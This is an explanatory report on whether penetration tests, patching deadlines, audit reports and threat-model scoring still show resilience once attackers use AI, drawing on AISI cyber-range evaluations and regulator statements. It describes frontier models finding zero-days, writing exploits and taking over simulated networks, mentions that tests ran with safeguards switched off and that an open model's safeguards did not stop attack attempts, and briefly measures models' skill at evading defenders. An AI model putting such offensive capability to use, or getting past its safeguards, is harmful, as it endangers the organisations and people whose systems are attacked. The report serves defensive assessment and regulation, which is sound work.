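# Measuring resilience against AI-enabled cyber attacks: penetration tests, patching, supplier reports and threat models

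## What does cyber assurance claim to show?

Cyber assurance is evidence, usually from a tester or an auditor, that an organisation offers to justify confidence in its security. Banks show it to regulators, suppliers to customers, and security managers to their boards. It includes penetration tests (authorised attacks on an agreed set of systems), records of how fast an organisation fixes flaws in its software, certificates and audit reports. Most of these forms of evidence developed when finding and exploiting a software flaw required scarce experts and often weeks of work. AI models now do much of that work faster and for less money. Regulators have therefore begun to ask how much this evidence shows about resilience to AI-enabled attacks, which are intrusions in which an AI model does a substantial part of finding flaws, exploiting them or moving through the network.

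### One flaw in a payroll system

Suppose a mid-sized bank pays its staff through an outside supplier's software. The supplier runs the payroll system on its own servers, holds every employee's salary and account number, and has a standing connection into the bank's network for exchanging staff records and payment files. The system's upload page has a mistake that makes the server run a specially made file as a program when it should only store it.

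That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker can use. An exploit is the working method or code that uses it, in this case the specially made file. The flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know of it or has not yet fixed it, so customers cannot remove it by updating. The maker's fix is a patch. Once the patch is out, the flaw becomes an "n-day". Everyone can then repair it, but attackers can also read about it. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) explains the terms zero-day and n-day.

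The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. An authorised organisation, often the software's maker, assigns the ID and publishes a record, so the supplier, the bank and their security tools can all use the same name for the same flaw. CVE IDs cover flaws in products and services, but not weaknesses such as a contractor's account that still works after the contractor has left the supplier. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds. Its *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2018) covers such weaknesses because it defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information asset or in a security control. A bank could therefore patch every CVE on its list and still have many vulnerabilities under APRA's definition.

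Many records carry a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 and counts 9.0 or above as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". The base score reflects the flaw itself. A separate environmental score accounts for where the flawed program runs, such as on the payroll server or on a disconnected training laptop. NIST's National Vulnerability Database does not supply environmental scores, so each organisation has to work out its own. A high score can also result from missing information, because NIST's practice was to assume the worst and enter a 10 when a maker announced a flaw without details.

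Base scores also rate flaws one at a time. In a June 2026 speech, APRA cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos model linked a series of minor flaws into a major breach without human help. APRA concluded that flaws once given low priority for repair now matter more.

Independent scores are getting scarcer as well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), NIST's database team processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. In April 2026 it stopped trying to add scores and other data to every record. It now prioritises flaws in federal or critical software and those in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. At the time, an engineer at Cisco was forecasting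 about 70,000 new CVEs for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. If the payroll supplier has a rule that it patches critical flaws within 14 days, the rule applies only once someone has rated a flaw critical, and that rating is increasingly likely to come from the software's own maker.

The danger that the upload flaw poses to the bank depends partly on who might attack. A threat model is a structured statement of who might attack, with what resources, by which routes and for what gain. For the payroll system, it might include a criminal group that wants to redirect salaries and another that wants only the supplier's connection into the bank. Resilience is the ability to resist an attack, limit its damage, keep critical services running and recover. The bank could lose the entire payroll system and still show resilience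 if the intruder gets no further and the bank pays staff on time from a backup file.

### The instruments

The bank and its supplier can draw on seven common kinds of evidence.

A vulnerability scan automatically checks machines for known flaws and unsafe settings. *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes scanning as the detection step in a longer process that begins with identifying the organisation's machines and ends with verifying repairs. If the inventory of machines is incomplete, the scan will miss the unlisted ones.

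In a penetration test, people try for a limited time to break into an agreed set of systems and report the flaws they could exploit. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares it to a health check at the doctor's. The CHECK scheme sets standards for tests of government departments, public bodies and critical national infrastructure.

In a red-team exercise, testers pursue a goal, such as reaching the payment systems, to see both whether they can achieve it and whether the defenders notice and respond. Since 2014, British financial regulators have examined systemically important firms under one such scheme, CBEST, which is described in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. A companion scheme, STAR-FS, opened this kind of test to a wider range of firms in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025).

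A patching target is a deadline for installing fixes, such as the supplier's 14 days. The evidence is the record of how often the organisation met that deadline.

An organisation receives a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, after an outside body audits its risk assessments, policies, responsibilities and reviews and finds that they meet the standard. The auditors do not try to break into the organisation's systems.

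A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an accountant's report on a supplier's security controls, the measures the supplier takes to prevent, detect or respond to incidents. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months.

In a supplier questionnaire, the supplier answers the bank's questions about its own security. In its guidance to firms, APRA lists these surveys, along with interviews, certificates, attestations and control tests, as ways to understand a supplier's security. It advises firms to consider how broad, deep and independent any such assurance is.

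| Instrument | Who produces it | How often, typically | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | The IT team or a hired service, using a software tool | Weekly or monthly, often daily for systems on the internet | Staff who install fixes |
| Penetration test | A specialist firm, or an internal team that does not run the system | About once a year and after large changes | Security managers, regulators, customers who ask |
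| Red-team exercise | Specialists who imitate real attackers | Every few years | The board and, in CBEST, the regulators |
| Patching record | The organisation's own tools | Monthly | Management and the board |
| ISO 27001 certificate | An accredited certification body | Every three years, with yearly check-ups | Customers and partners |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant whom the supplier hires | Yearly | The supplier's customers |
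| Supplier questionnaire | The supplier, answering the customer | Before the contract, then yearly | The customer's supplier-risk staff |

### From past evidence to a future attack

All of these rest on the same reasoning. Somebody examined some systems, at some time and with some amount of effort, and either found them in order or found problems that the organisation then fixed. The reader is supposed to conclude that a future attack on the whole organisation would fail or do limited harm. The evidence alone supports much less. According to an explanatory article on the Cybertzar site, a well-scoped penetration test shows roughly that the tested components had sensible settings and no common or publicly known flaws at the time of the test. Confidence about next year requires further assumptions, and AI makes three of them harder to rely on.

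One assumption is that the tester's effort resembles the attacker's. The idea that a test should match its attacker is old, and UK government guidance, *Penetration testing* (2016), already tells teams to add exploratory testing for flaws that more advanced attackers could use. If the bank pays two skilled testers for ten days and they fail to get in, it has learned something about attackers who would put in about the same effort, but little about an attacker who can make a thousand attempts. Buyers could accept this limit while testers and attackers drew on the same small pool of experts at similar prices, but APRA said in its June speech that AI was dramatically cutting the skill and resources a potent attack requires. The assumption may still hold where testers use the same models, but a bank would have to ask whether its testers do.

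Patching targets assume that defenders have time between disclosure and exploitation. A patch reveals where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program. A 14-day deadline protects a payroll server only if attackers usually need longer than that to build an exploit, or usually attack someone else first. Google's threat researchers found in September 2026 that attackers were getting better at using AI to study patches. They attributed the year's rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk exploits rather than a large increase in new zero-days, as Greig reported. The researchers suggested that attackers might prefer this to hunting for unknown flaws because it is an easier or more efficient use of AI tools.

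Certificates and audit reports depend most on the remaining assumption, that the period examined resembles the period ahead. One public example, METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), covers the platform that METR, a nonprofit, uses to evaluate AI models. The auditor's opinion applies as of 1 August 2025, but the auditor signed it on 16 December, so it was already four and a half months out of date when customers could first read it. The auditor also warned that controls may become inadequate "because of changes in conditions", and an auditor's report on IBM has almost the same sentence. This wording is standard and is no criticism of either organisation. But a new generation of attack tools is surely such a change, and it can make the auditor's conclusion wrong even if nothing changes at the supplier.

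### Existence, operation and effectiveness

The word "effective" causes much of the confusion about assurance. NIST's glossary entry *security control assessment* separates three things that an assessor might establish about a control: that the organisation implemented it correctly, that it operates as intended, and that it produces the desired outcome.

The supplier's 14-day rule can exist and operate as intended but still may not stop a given attacker. The rule exists if the supplier has written it down, set up a process and put someone in charge. It operated if the records show that, say, 97 of last year's 100 critical patches were installed on time. But if an attacker has a working exploit on day three, a server patched on day 14 is exposed for eleven days, and that patch still counts among the 97 successes.

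Without a threat model, an auditor can still check that a control exists and operates, but judging its effectiveness requires naming an attacker. Under NIST's definition, an assessor measures the outcome against the system's security requirements. If the people who wrote those requirements didn't consider a fast attacker, a control could pass the checks for existence, operation and effectiveness and still fail in practice.

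Questionnaires mostly show that controls exist. ISO 27001 certificates add some evidence of operation, since auditors look at samples of records. METR's Type 1 report covers only the design of controls. Its auditor found that they would be suitable if they operated effectively, but did not examine whether they did. METR also lists regular vulnerability scans and penetration tests among its security commitments, so a customer can infer that tests are supposed to happen, but not what they found. Type 2 reports and patching records do show operation. Auditors generally use "operating effectiveness" to mean roughly that the control ran as designed throughout the period. A scan shows that the machines it reached were free of the flaws it looked for. Only penetration tests and red-team exercises test a control against someone trying to defeat it, and they show only how it held up against a particular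 team working under a particular contract.

### How APRA came to raise the problem

Australian financial firms have been required to keep their testing in step with attackers since July 2019, when CPS 234 took effect. The nature and frequency of a firm's tests must be commensurate with, among other things, "the rate at which the vulnerabilities and threats change". If a supplier manages some of the firm's data and the firm relies on that supplier's own tests, the firm must assess those tests by the same criteria. APRA's guidance calls for testing a sufficient set of controls at least once a year, and for testing throughout the year those that protect systems exposed to the internet or other untrusted environments. For an Australian version of the example bank, the payroll supplier's yearly test could therefore stop meeting the standard if vulnerabilities or threats began to change faster,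 even though the standard and the test stayed the same.

In late 2025 APRA reviewed how 11 banks, insurers and superannuation trustees (the managers of Australian workplace pensions) used and governed AI in their own businesses. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a letter on 30 April, APRA combined the review's findings with the news about Mythos and called on the industry for a "step-change" in managing AI-related risks.

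The letter, APRA (2026), reports gaps in the scope and coverage of the firms' security testing, both for their own AI and for attackers' use of AI. The firms' timelines for patching and for correcting system settings did not consistently keep pace with the faster threat. APRA did not publish how many firms fell short. The firms were among the largest in their industries, so the findings probably understate the problems at other firms.

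APRA's letter also criticised firms for relying on "point in time and sample based" assurance of the AI systems they deploy. APRA argued that such methods suit probabilistic models badly, because these models learn, adapt and degrade over time. The criticism is easy to misread as a verdict on annual penetration tests and SOC 2 reports. A deployed model may change after it is examined, whereas a payroll server may be identical in June and December. June's evidence about the server may well lose value because attackers have changed, but establishing that takes evidence about attackers, which APRA's remark about model drift does not provide.

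When APRA released the letter, it said that it proposed no additional requirements "at this stage", but that firms needed to find and patch vulnerabilities much faster. In June it spoke of patching at "machine speed". That month and the next, it held nine roundtables with ASIC, the Australian markets regulator, which drew more than 380 organisations. APRA and ASIC's *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026), published in August, reports that participants spoke of a growing urgency to back awareness with evidence of implementation, practical testing and measurable resilience. The examples include tested backup and recovery arrangements, crisis exercises, and proof that the firm fixes vulnerabilities "within acceptable timeframes". The regulators did not specify how many days are acceptable, and a bank could work out a number only from how fast attackers now move.

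## What can AI-equipped attackers do now?

How fast an attacker moves depends on how much of the work a model can take over, and an intrusion involves several kinds of work. Someone attacking the payroll supplier would first look for machines the supplier has exposed to the internet (reconnaissance). They would then find a flaw, such as the one in the upload page, and build an exploit for it to get in. From the payroll server they would move to other machines until they reached their goal, perhaps the salary file or the connection into the bank.

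Models now do some of the work at each of these stages, but researchers have measured the middle of an intrusion much better than its beginning and end. For reconnaissance, attackers connect a model to ordinary scanning tools through software that NCSC calls an "agentic offensive framework". According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, these frameworks let a model plan a step, examine the result and adapt its next attempt. The model reads the scan results and acts on them, which a person has to do with a conventional scanner. Researchers have less evidence about gaining entry, because most tests start the model inside the network.

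### Finding flaws and building exploits

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old. According to the security company Coalfire's *Collapse of Enterprise Security Timelines* (2026), the flaws were in every major operating system and web browser, and the model had also written working exploits. No bank or payroll supplier can avoid using such software. But the count doesn't show how many of the flaws would help someone break into a particular company, since some are useful only to an attacker who can already run programs on the machine.

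Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which let participating technology vendors use the model to find and fix flaws. This would give the vendors a head start on attackers, who had nothing comparable yet.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), from Arizona State University, describes finding software flaws with models that anyone could buy, mostly versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The researchers had the model study a program, narrow the search to the parts and kinds of mistake that mattered most, propose specific flaws and then test each proposal by running the program. The last step weeds out many of the false reports that models otherwise produce. Work of this kind produced about 200 distinct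 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on web servers and phones worldwide. More than 20 of the bugs have CVE IDs so far, and one had survived over four years of continuous automated testing and several rounds of human review. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested its own systems with several recent models, every model found something worth patching.

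The model had more trouble building the exploit for the four-year-old kernel flaw. It spent two days trying and failing to get around one of the kernel's built-in protections. A human expert found a way through using an unrelated part of the kernel, and the model then completed the remaining steps with some further guidance. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that exploiting complex flaws in a hardened kernel still requires human expertise at critical points. They used Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026, and several stronger models have appeared since.

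ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests this stage alone. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and records how close the model gets to an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choosing. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it in July. The most capable models produced such an exploit for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

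Finding a flaw and exploiting it in one go is harder. The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days. One of them, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a browser, but Irregular had switched off a protective barrier that is normally on, so that flaw alone would not have been enough for a full break-in.

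Neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still judged that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Irregular's results and OpenAI's judgement are compatible if "hardened" covers more systems than "fully hardened" does. This distinction gives a bank little reassurance unless it knows which term describes its own systems.

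### How long a task can a model finish?

AISI has tried to turn results of this kind into a trend by estimating the length of task each model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The tasks are self-contained problems, such as exploiting a weakness in a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text, usually a few characters long) per task. AISI calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

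In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the new rate the length grows almost 6-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the old one. Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin.

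It is hard to say by how much, because the test was nearly too easy for these models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the cap on tokens, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. The evidence for the earlier acceleration is stronger. Leaving any single model out of the data keeps the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks in general.

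### What more computing buys

A real intrusion involves a sequence of many such tasks, and getting stuck on one can end it. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it can safely run and measure attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it (an earlier estimate was 14). Another range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

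Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No earlier model had finished Cooling Tower.

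Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by three or more successes about 13% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because the earlier version could not complete that range. Later models have continued to improve, with The Decoder reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones.

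How far a model gets also depends on how much computing the attacker pays for. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose log-linearly with the computing spent per attempt. This means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps:

average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

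Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so b, the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase in tokens, is about 6 for this model. AISI saw no levelling off up to 100 million tokens. If the trend continued, a billion tokens would bring the average to about 22 steps, which Mythos Preview reached with 100 million. Moving to the newer model therefore helped roughly as much as using ten times the tokens. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so a billion tokens at the same price would cost only about $850. The person running the model needed no more skill to get the extra steps.

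A tester with a small token budget can easily underestimate what AI models can do. The Decoder reported that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the network was safe from all of them. Stopping early used to matter less because many older models could not stay on task for long, and AISI found that a larger budget mostly increased the cost.

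Attackers can also try again. With a success rate of 6 in 10, three independent attempts would all fail only about 6% of the time (0.4³). On a real network the attempts would not be independent, because a failed attempt might alert someone who then shuts the attacker out.

These two ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The designers had also built in a route to the goal and started the model inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

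### A better-defended network

AISI built its next major range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and without planting a route for attackers. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate Windows networks. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers looks for attacks. NCSC helped review the design. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

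AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models gained administrative control of a simulated research network in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hint about how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

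| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, of those that finished | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also describes several ways the range was easier to attack than a real network. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the runs are little evidence of whether the models could have gained entry. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The software on the machines lacked the latest patches. Automated defences were running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.

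In other ways Zero Energy was harder to attack than many real companies, because it had no forgotten old machines and no employees to make mistakes. AISI also regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him cautioning that the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

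Models may be improving more slowly at evasion than at the rest of an intrusion. Irregular's evaluation included 22 short challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on those about attacking networks and those about finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion it averaged 52%, up from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set is too small to base a defence on, but it suggests that Zero Energy left out the part of the problem that models are worst at.

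All of these tests also took place with the models' safeguards switched off. The public versions refuse many harmful requests, and OpenAI says it strengthened those protections for GPT-6 Astra. To get the performance AISI measured, an attacker has to get past the safeguards or find a comparable model without them.

### How long restricted access protects defenders

Glasswing's head start over other developers was short. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that it was already on general release. GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's explanation is that these abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product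 of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, one developer's restraint can't hold them back for long, because its competitors will produce them just by making better coding assistants.

GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could watch for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone can download the model's parameters, strip out its safeguards and run it on private machines, and the developer can't recall the copies. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore the time defenders have before attackers get similar abilities without supervision.

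AISI measured this lag by finding the closed model whose performance each open model most closely matched. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the ranges. That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that the 100-million-token run that cost $85 with Opus would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress.

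AISI's comparison predates any open model that could match the jump in April. The next strong open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July. It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. So an open model had finished The Last Ones within about four months of Mythos Preview. But in 41 tries on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that ran the attacker's code. The lag may well be longer for building difficult exploits than for moving through a weak network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

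Based on a lag of 4 to 6 months, NCSC's Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Software makers and their customers have to share that time. If the lag is six months and a software maker with early access needs four months to find a flaw, write a patch and test it, the payroll supplier has two months to install the patch before an open model might find the same flaw. Early access doesn't help the supplier if the software's maker has gone out of business or never had that access.

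### Attacks outside the laboratory

Establishing what attackers have already done with AI is harder, because an intrusion doesn't usually reveal whether a person or a model wrote the commands. The model's developer is best placed to know. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used its Claude model. They had used Anthropic's own service, so the company could examine their requests and what the model did. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no such record with anyone, so evidence this good will probably become rarer as open models improve.

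The evidence is weaker for the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The department announced disruption to its online services on 27 November 2026 and later confirmed that an attack had caused it. Parts of its website were down, but it continued to pay benefits and state pensions as normal. Three days after the announcement, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. He cited the "speed and nature of the activity" and what investigators had found since (LBC, *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*). Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary attack scripts are fast too. The government has not said which tools or methods the attackers used, and its investigation was still under way when Burnham spoke. A model may have run much of the intrusion or may only have helped someone write a script.

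The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission, but gives no details of what the AI did.

NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, with organisations in several sectors describing automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in their internet-facing systems. Some attempts took services down or gave the attackers a foothold. NCSC found that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The weaknesses were not new, and the tools did not let attackers do anything that ordinary criminals couldn't already do. Google similarly found in September that attackers preferred recently patched flaws to zero-days.

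The attacks NCSC describes are much less inventive than what AISI saw on Zero Energy. One possible reason is that safeguards and restricted access are keeping the strongest models away from attackers, in which case attacks should become more sophisticated as open models catch up. Another is that attackers don't need anything better while so many organisations leave known flaws unpatched. Both could be true, but if the second reason matters more, tighter control of the strongest models will do little to protect a payroll supplier that is slow to patch.

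## What should a threat model assume about an attacker who uses AI?

The bank and its payroll supplier can't control which AI models attackers obtain, but they have to decide what to assume about those attackers. They record these assumptions in the threat model, which staff use when they commission tests and choose defences. If the threat model assumes too weak an attacker, even a careful penetration test will stop too early.

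### How attacks drop out of a threat model

A conventional threat model starts with what an attacker might want, such as the salary file, and lists the routes to it. The list soon becomes too long to act on, so defenders drop the routes that look too expensive or too difficult for the attackers they expect. For the payroll system, they might plan for a stolen password but not for an unknown flaw in the upload page, because anyone able to find such a flaw would presumably attack a bigger company.

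Laboratories that evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls under an international scheme also assume an attacker of a certain strength. They follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 18045. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators need not test flaws that only an attacker stronger than the one assumed could exploit. A product can pass with a known flaw of this kind, called a "residual vulnerability".

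Nobody can defend against everything, so a threat model has to leave some attacks out. The bank often drops an attack because few people have the skill to carry it out, not because its systems would prevent it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders have relied for more than a decade on the scarcity of skilled attackers, which pushed attackers towards either a few valuable targets or crude automated attacks on many. When skilled work becomes cheap, a dropped attack can become practical without any change to the payroll system, so nothing at the bank prompts anyone to reconsider it. Dropped attacks also tend to have no test and nobody responsible for them, so the bank is unlikely to discover the change by accident.

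*LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that the risk rating from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, takes the attacker's skill into account, whereas CVSS does not. The paper suggests that a lack of knowledge may no longer be much of an obstacle, and that the resources an attack requires may matter more.

### Scoring one attack twice

The Common Criteria method scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points. The total is the "attack potential" an attacker needs, so a low total means an easy attack.

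Suppose the flaw in the payroll software's upload page is well hidden. An expert starting from nothing might need two months to find it, get a file past the page's checks and make the exploit reliable. Suppose also that a proficient user, someone familiar with the security of such systems but not an expert, does the same in a day with an AI model. In both cases the attacker needs only public information, an ordinary computer and access to the upload page, which is open to the internet.

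| Factor | Points in the method | Expert, two months | Proficient user with AI, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | From 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
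| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **13** | **3** |
| **Rating** | | **Enhanced-Basic** | **Basic** |

The rating bands are Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). A fall of one band can reverse the evaluator's verdict. The method has five levels of vulnerability analysis, and the lowest two require a product to resist only Basic attackers. At 13 points, the payroll program could pass at those two levels with the flaw recorded as residual, but at 3 points the same code fails at all five.

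The saving in time matters more here than the saving in skill. If a proficient user replaced the expert but still needed two months, the total would be 10, which is still Enhanced-Basic. If the expert were still necessary but finished in a day, the total would be 6, which is Basic.

A day is realistic for only some attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's simulated research network, but an earlier model needed a human expert's help to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel. The second score suits an ordinary mistake in business software better than a flaw in a heavily protected system.

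The equipment score depends on who can get the model. One reason Common Criteria counts equipment as bespoke is that it is so specialised that its distribution is restricted. Mythos Preview fitted that description in April 2026, when only selected organisations could use it. An attack that depended on such a model would score 7 points for equipment, making the total 10 and the rating Enhanced-Basic. The total would fall to 3 on the day somebody released an equally good model for anyone to download, because the model would then be standard equipment. This is an interpretation, since the method has no category for AI models.

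The car industry's security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, uses a similar scale. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) notes that assessors rate time and expertise against what experts know at the point of assessment. In its examples, changes in that knowledge move the two factors by up to 16 points, which is more than the width of the high, medium or low feasibility band. A reader therefore can't tell whether a score still holds unless it is dated.

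Those who run the method have been slow to address attackers' use of AI. ISO (2026) lists revised terminology and evaluation steps among the main changes in the edition it published in May, but no change to the points. The new edition does make the annex on vulnerability assessment part of the standard's requirements. In the 2022 methodology, that annex was labelled informative and said that the point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting. CCUF (2026), a forum of Common Criteria users, listed AI projects for the standards committee, but they concern products that contain AI rather than attackers who use it. A bank that borrows the table for its own threat model can adjust the assumptions now.

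### What stays expensive

AI does little to help an attacker who needs physical access to a machine. If the payroll attack required difficult access, such as repeated visits to a locked server room, its score would rise by 10 points, to 23 (High) without AI and 13 (Enhanced-Basic) with AI. If it instead required critical design knowledge, which only a few people at the maker have, its score would rise by 11 points, to 24 (High) without AI and 14 (Moderate) with AI. With both requirements, the AI-assisted attack would score 24 (High). AI also doesn't make special laboratory equipment less scarce.

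Limiting an attacker's access protects less when the limit is on how long the access lasts. In one of Common Criteria's examples, an attack takes two weeks but the owner changes the key every week, so the evaluator treats the attack as impossible. If an AI model cuts the work to a day, the attacker can finish before the key changes. Any control in the threat model that relies on the attacker running out of time needs to be reassessed using the time the attack would take with AI.

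Keeping a design secret protects a system only while attackers need to know the design. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack on cars that works without a model of the vehicle's behaviour. Removing the need for that knowledge cut the score by 13 points and raised the attack's feasibility by two bands. This change came from a different attack method, not from AI, but a language model that works out a program's design from its compiled code could have the same effect.

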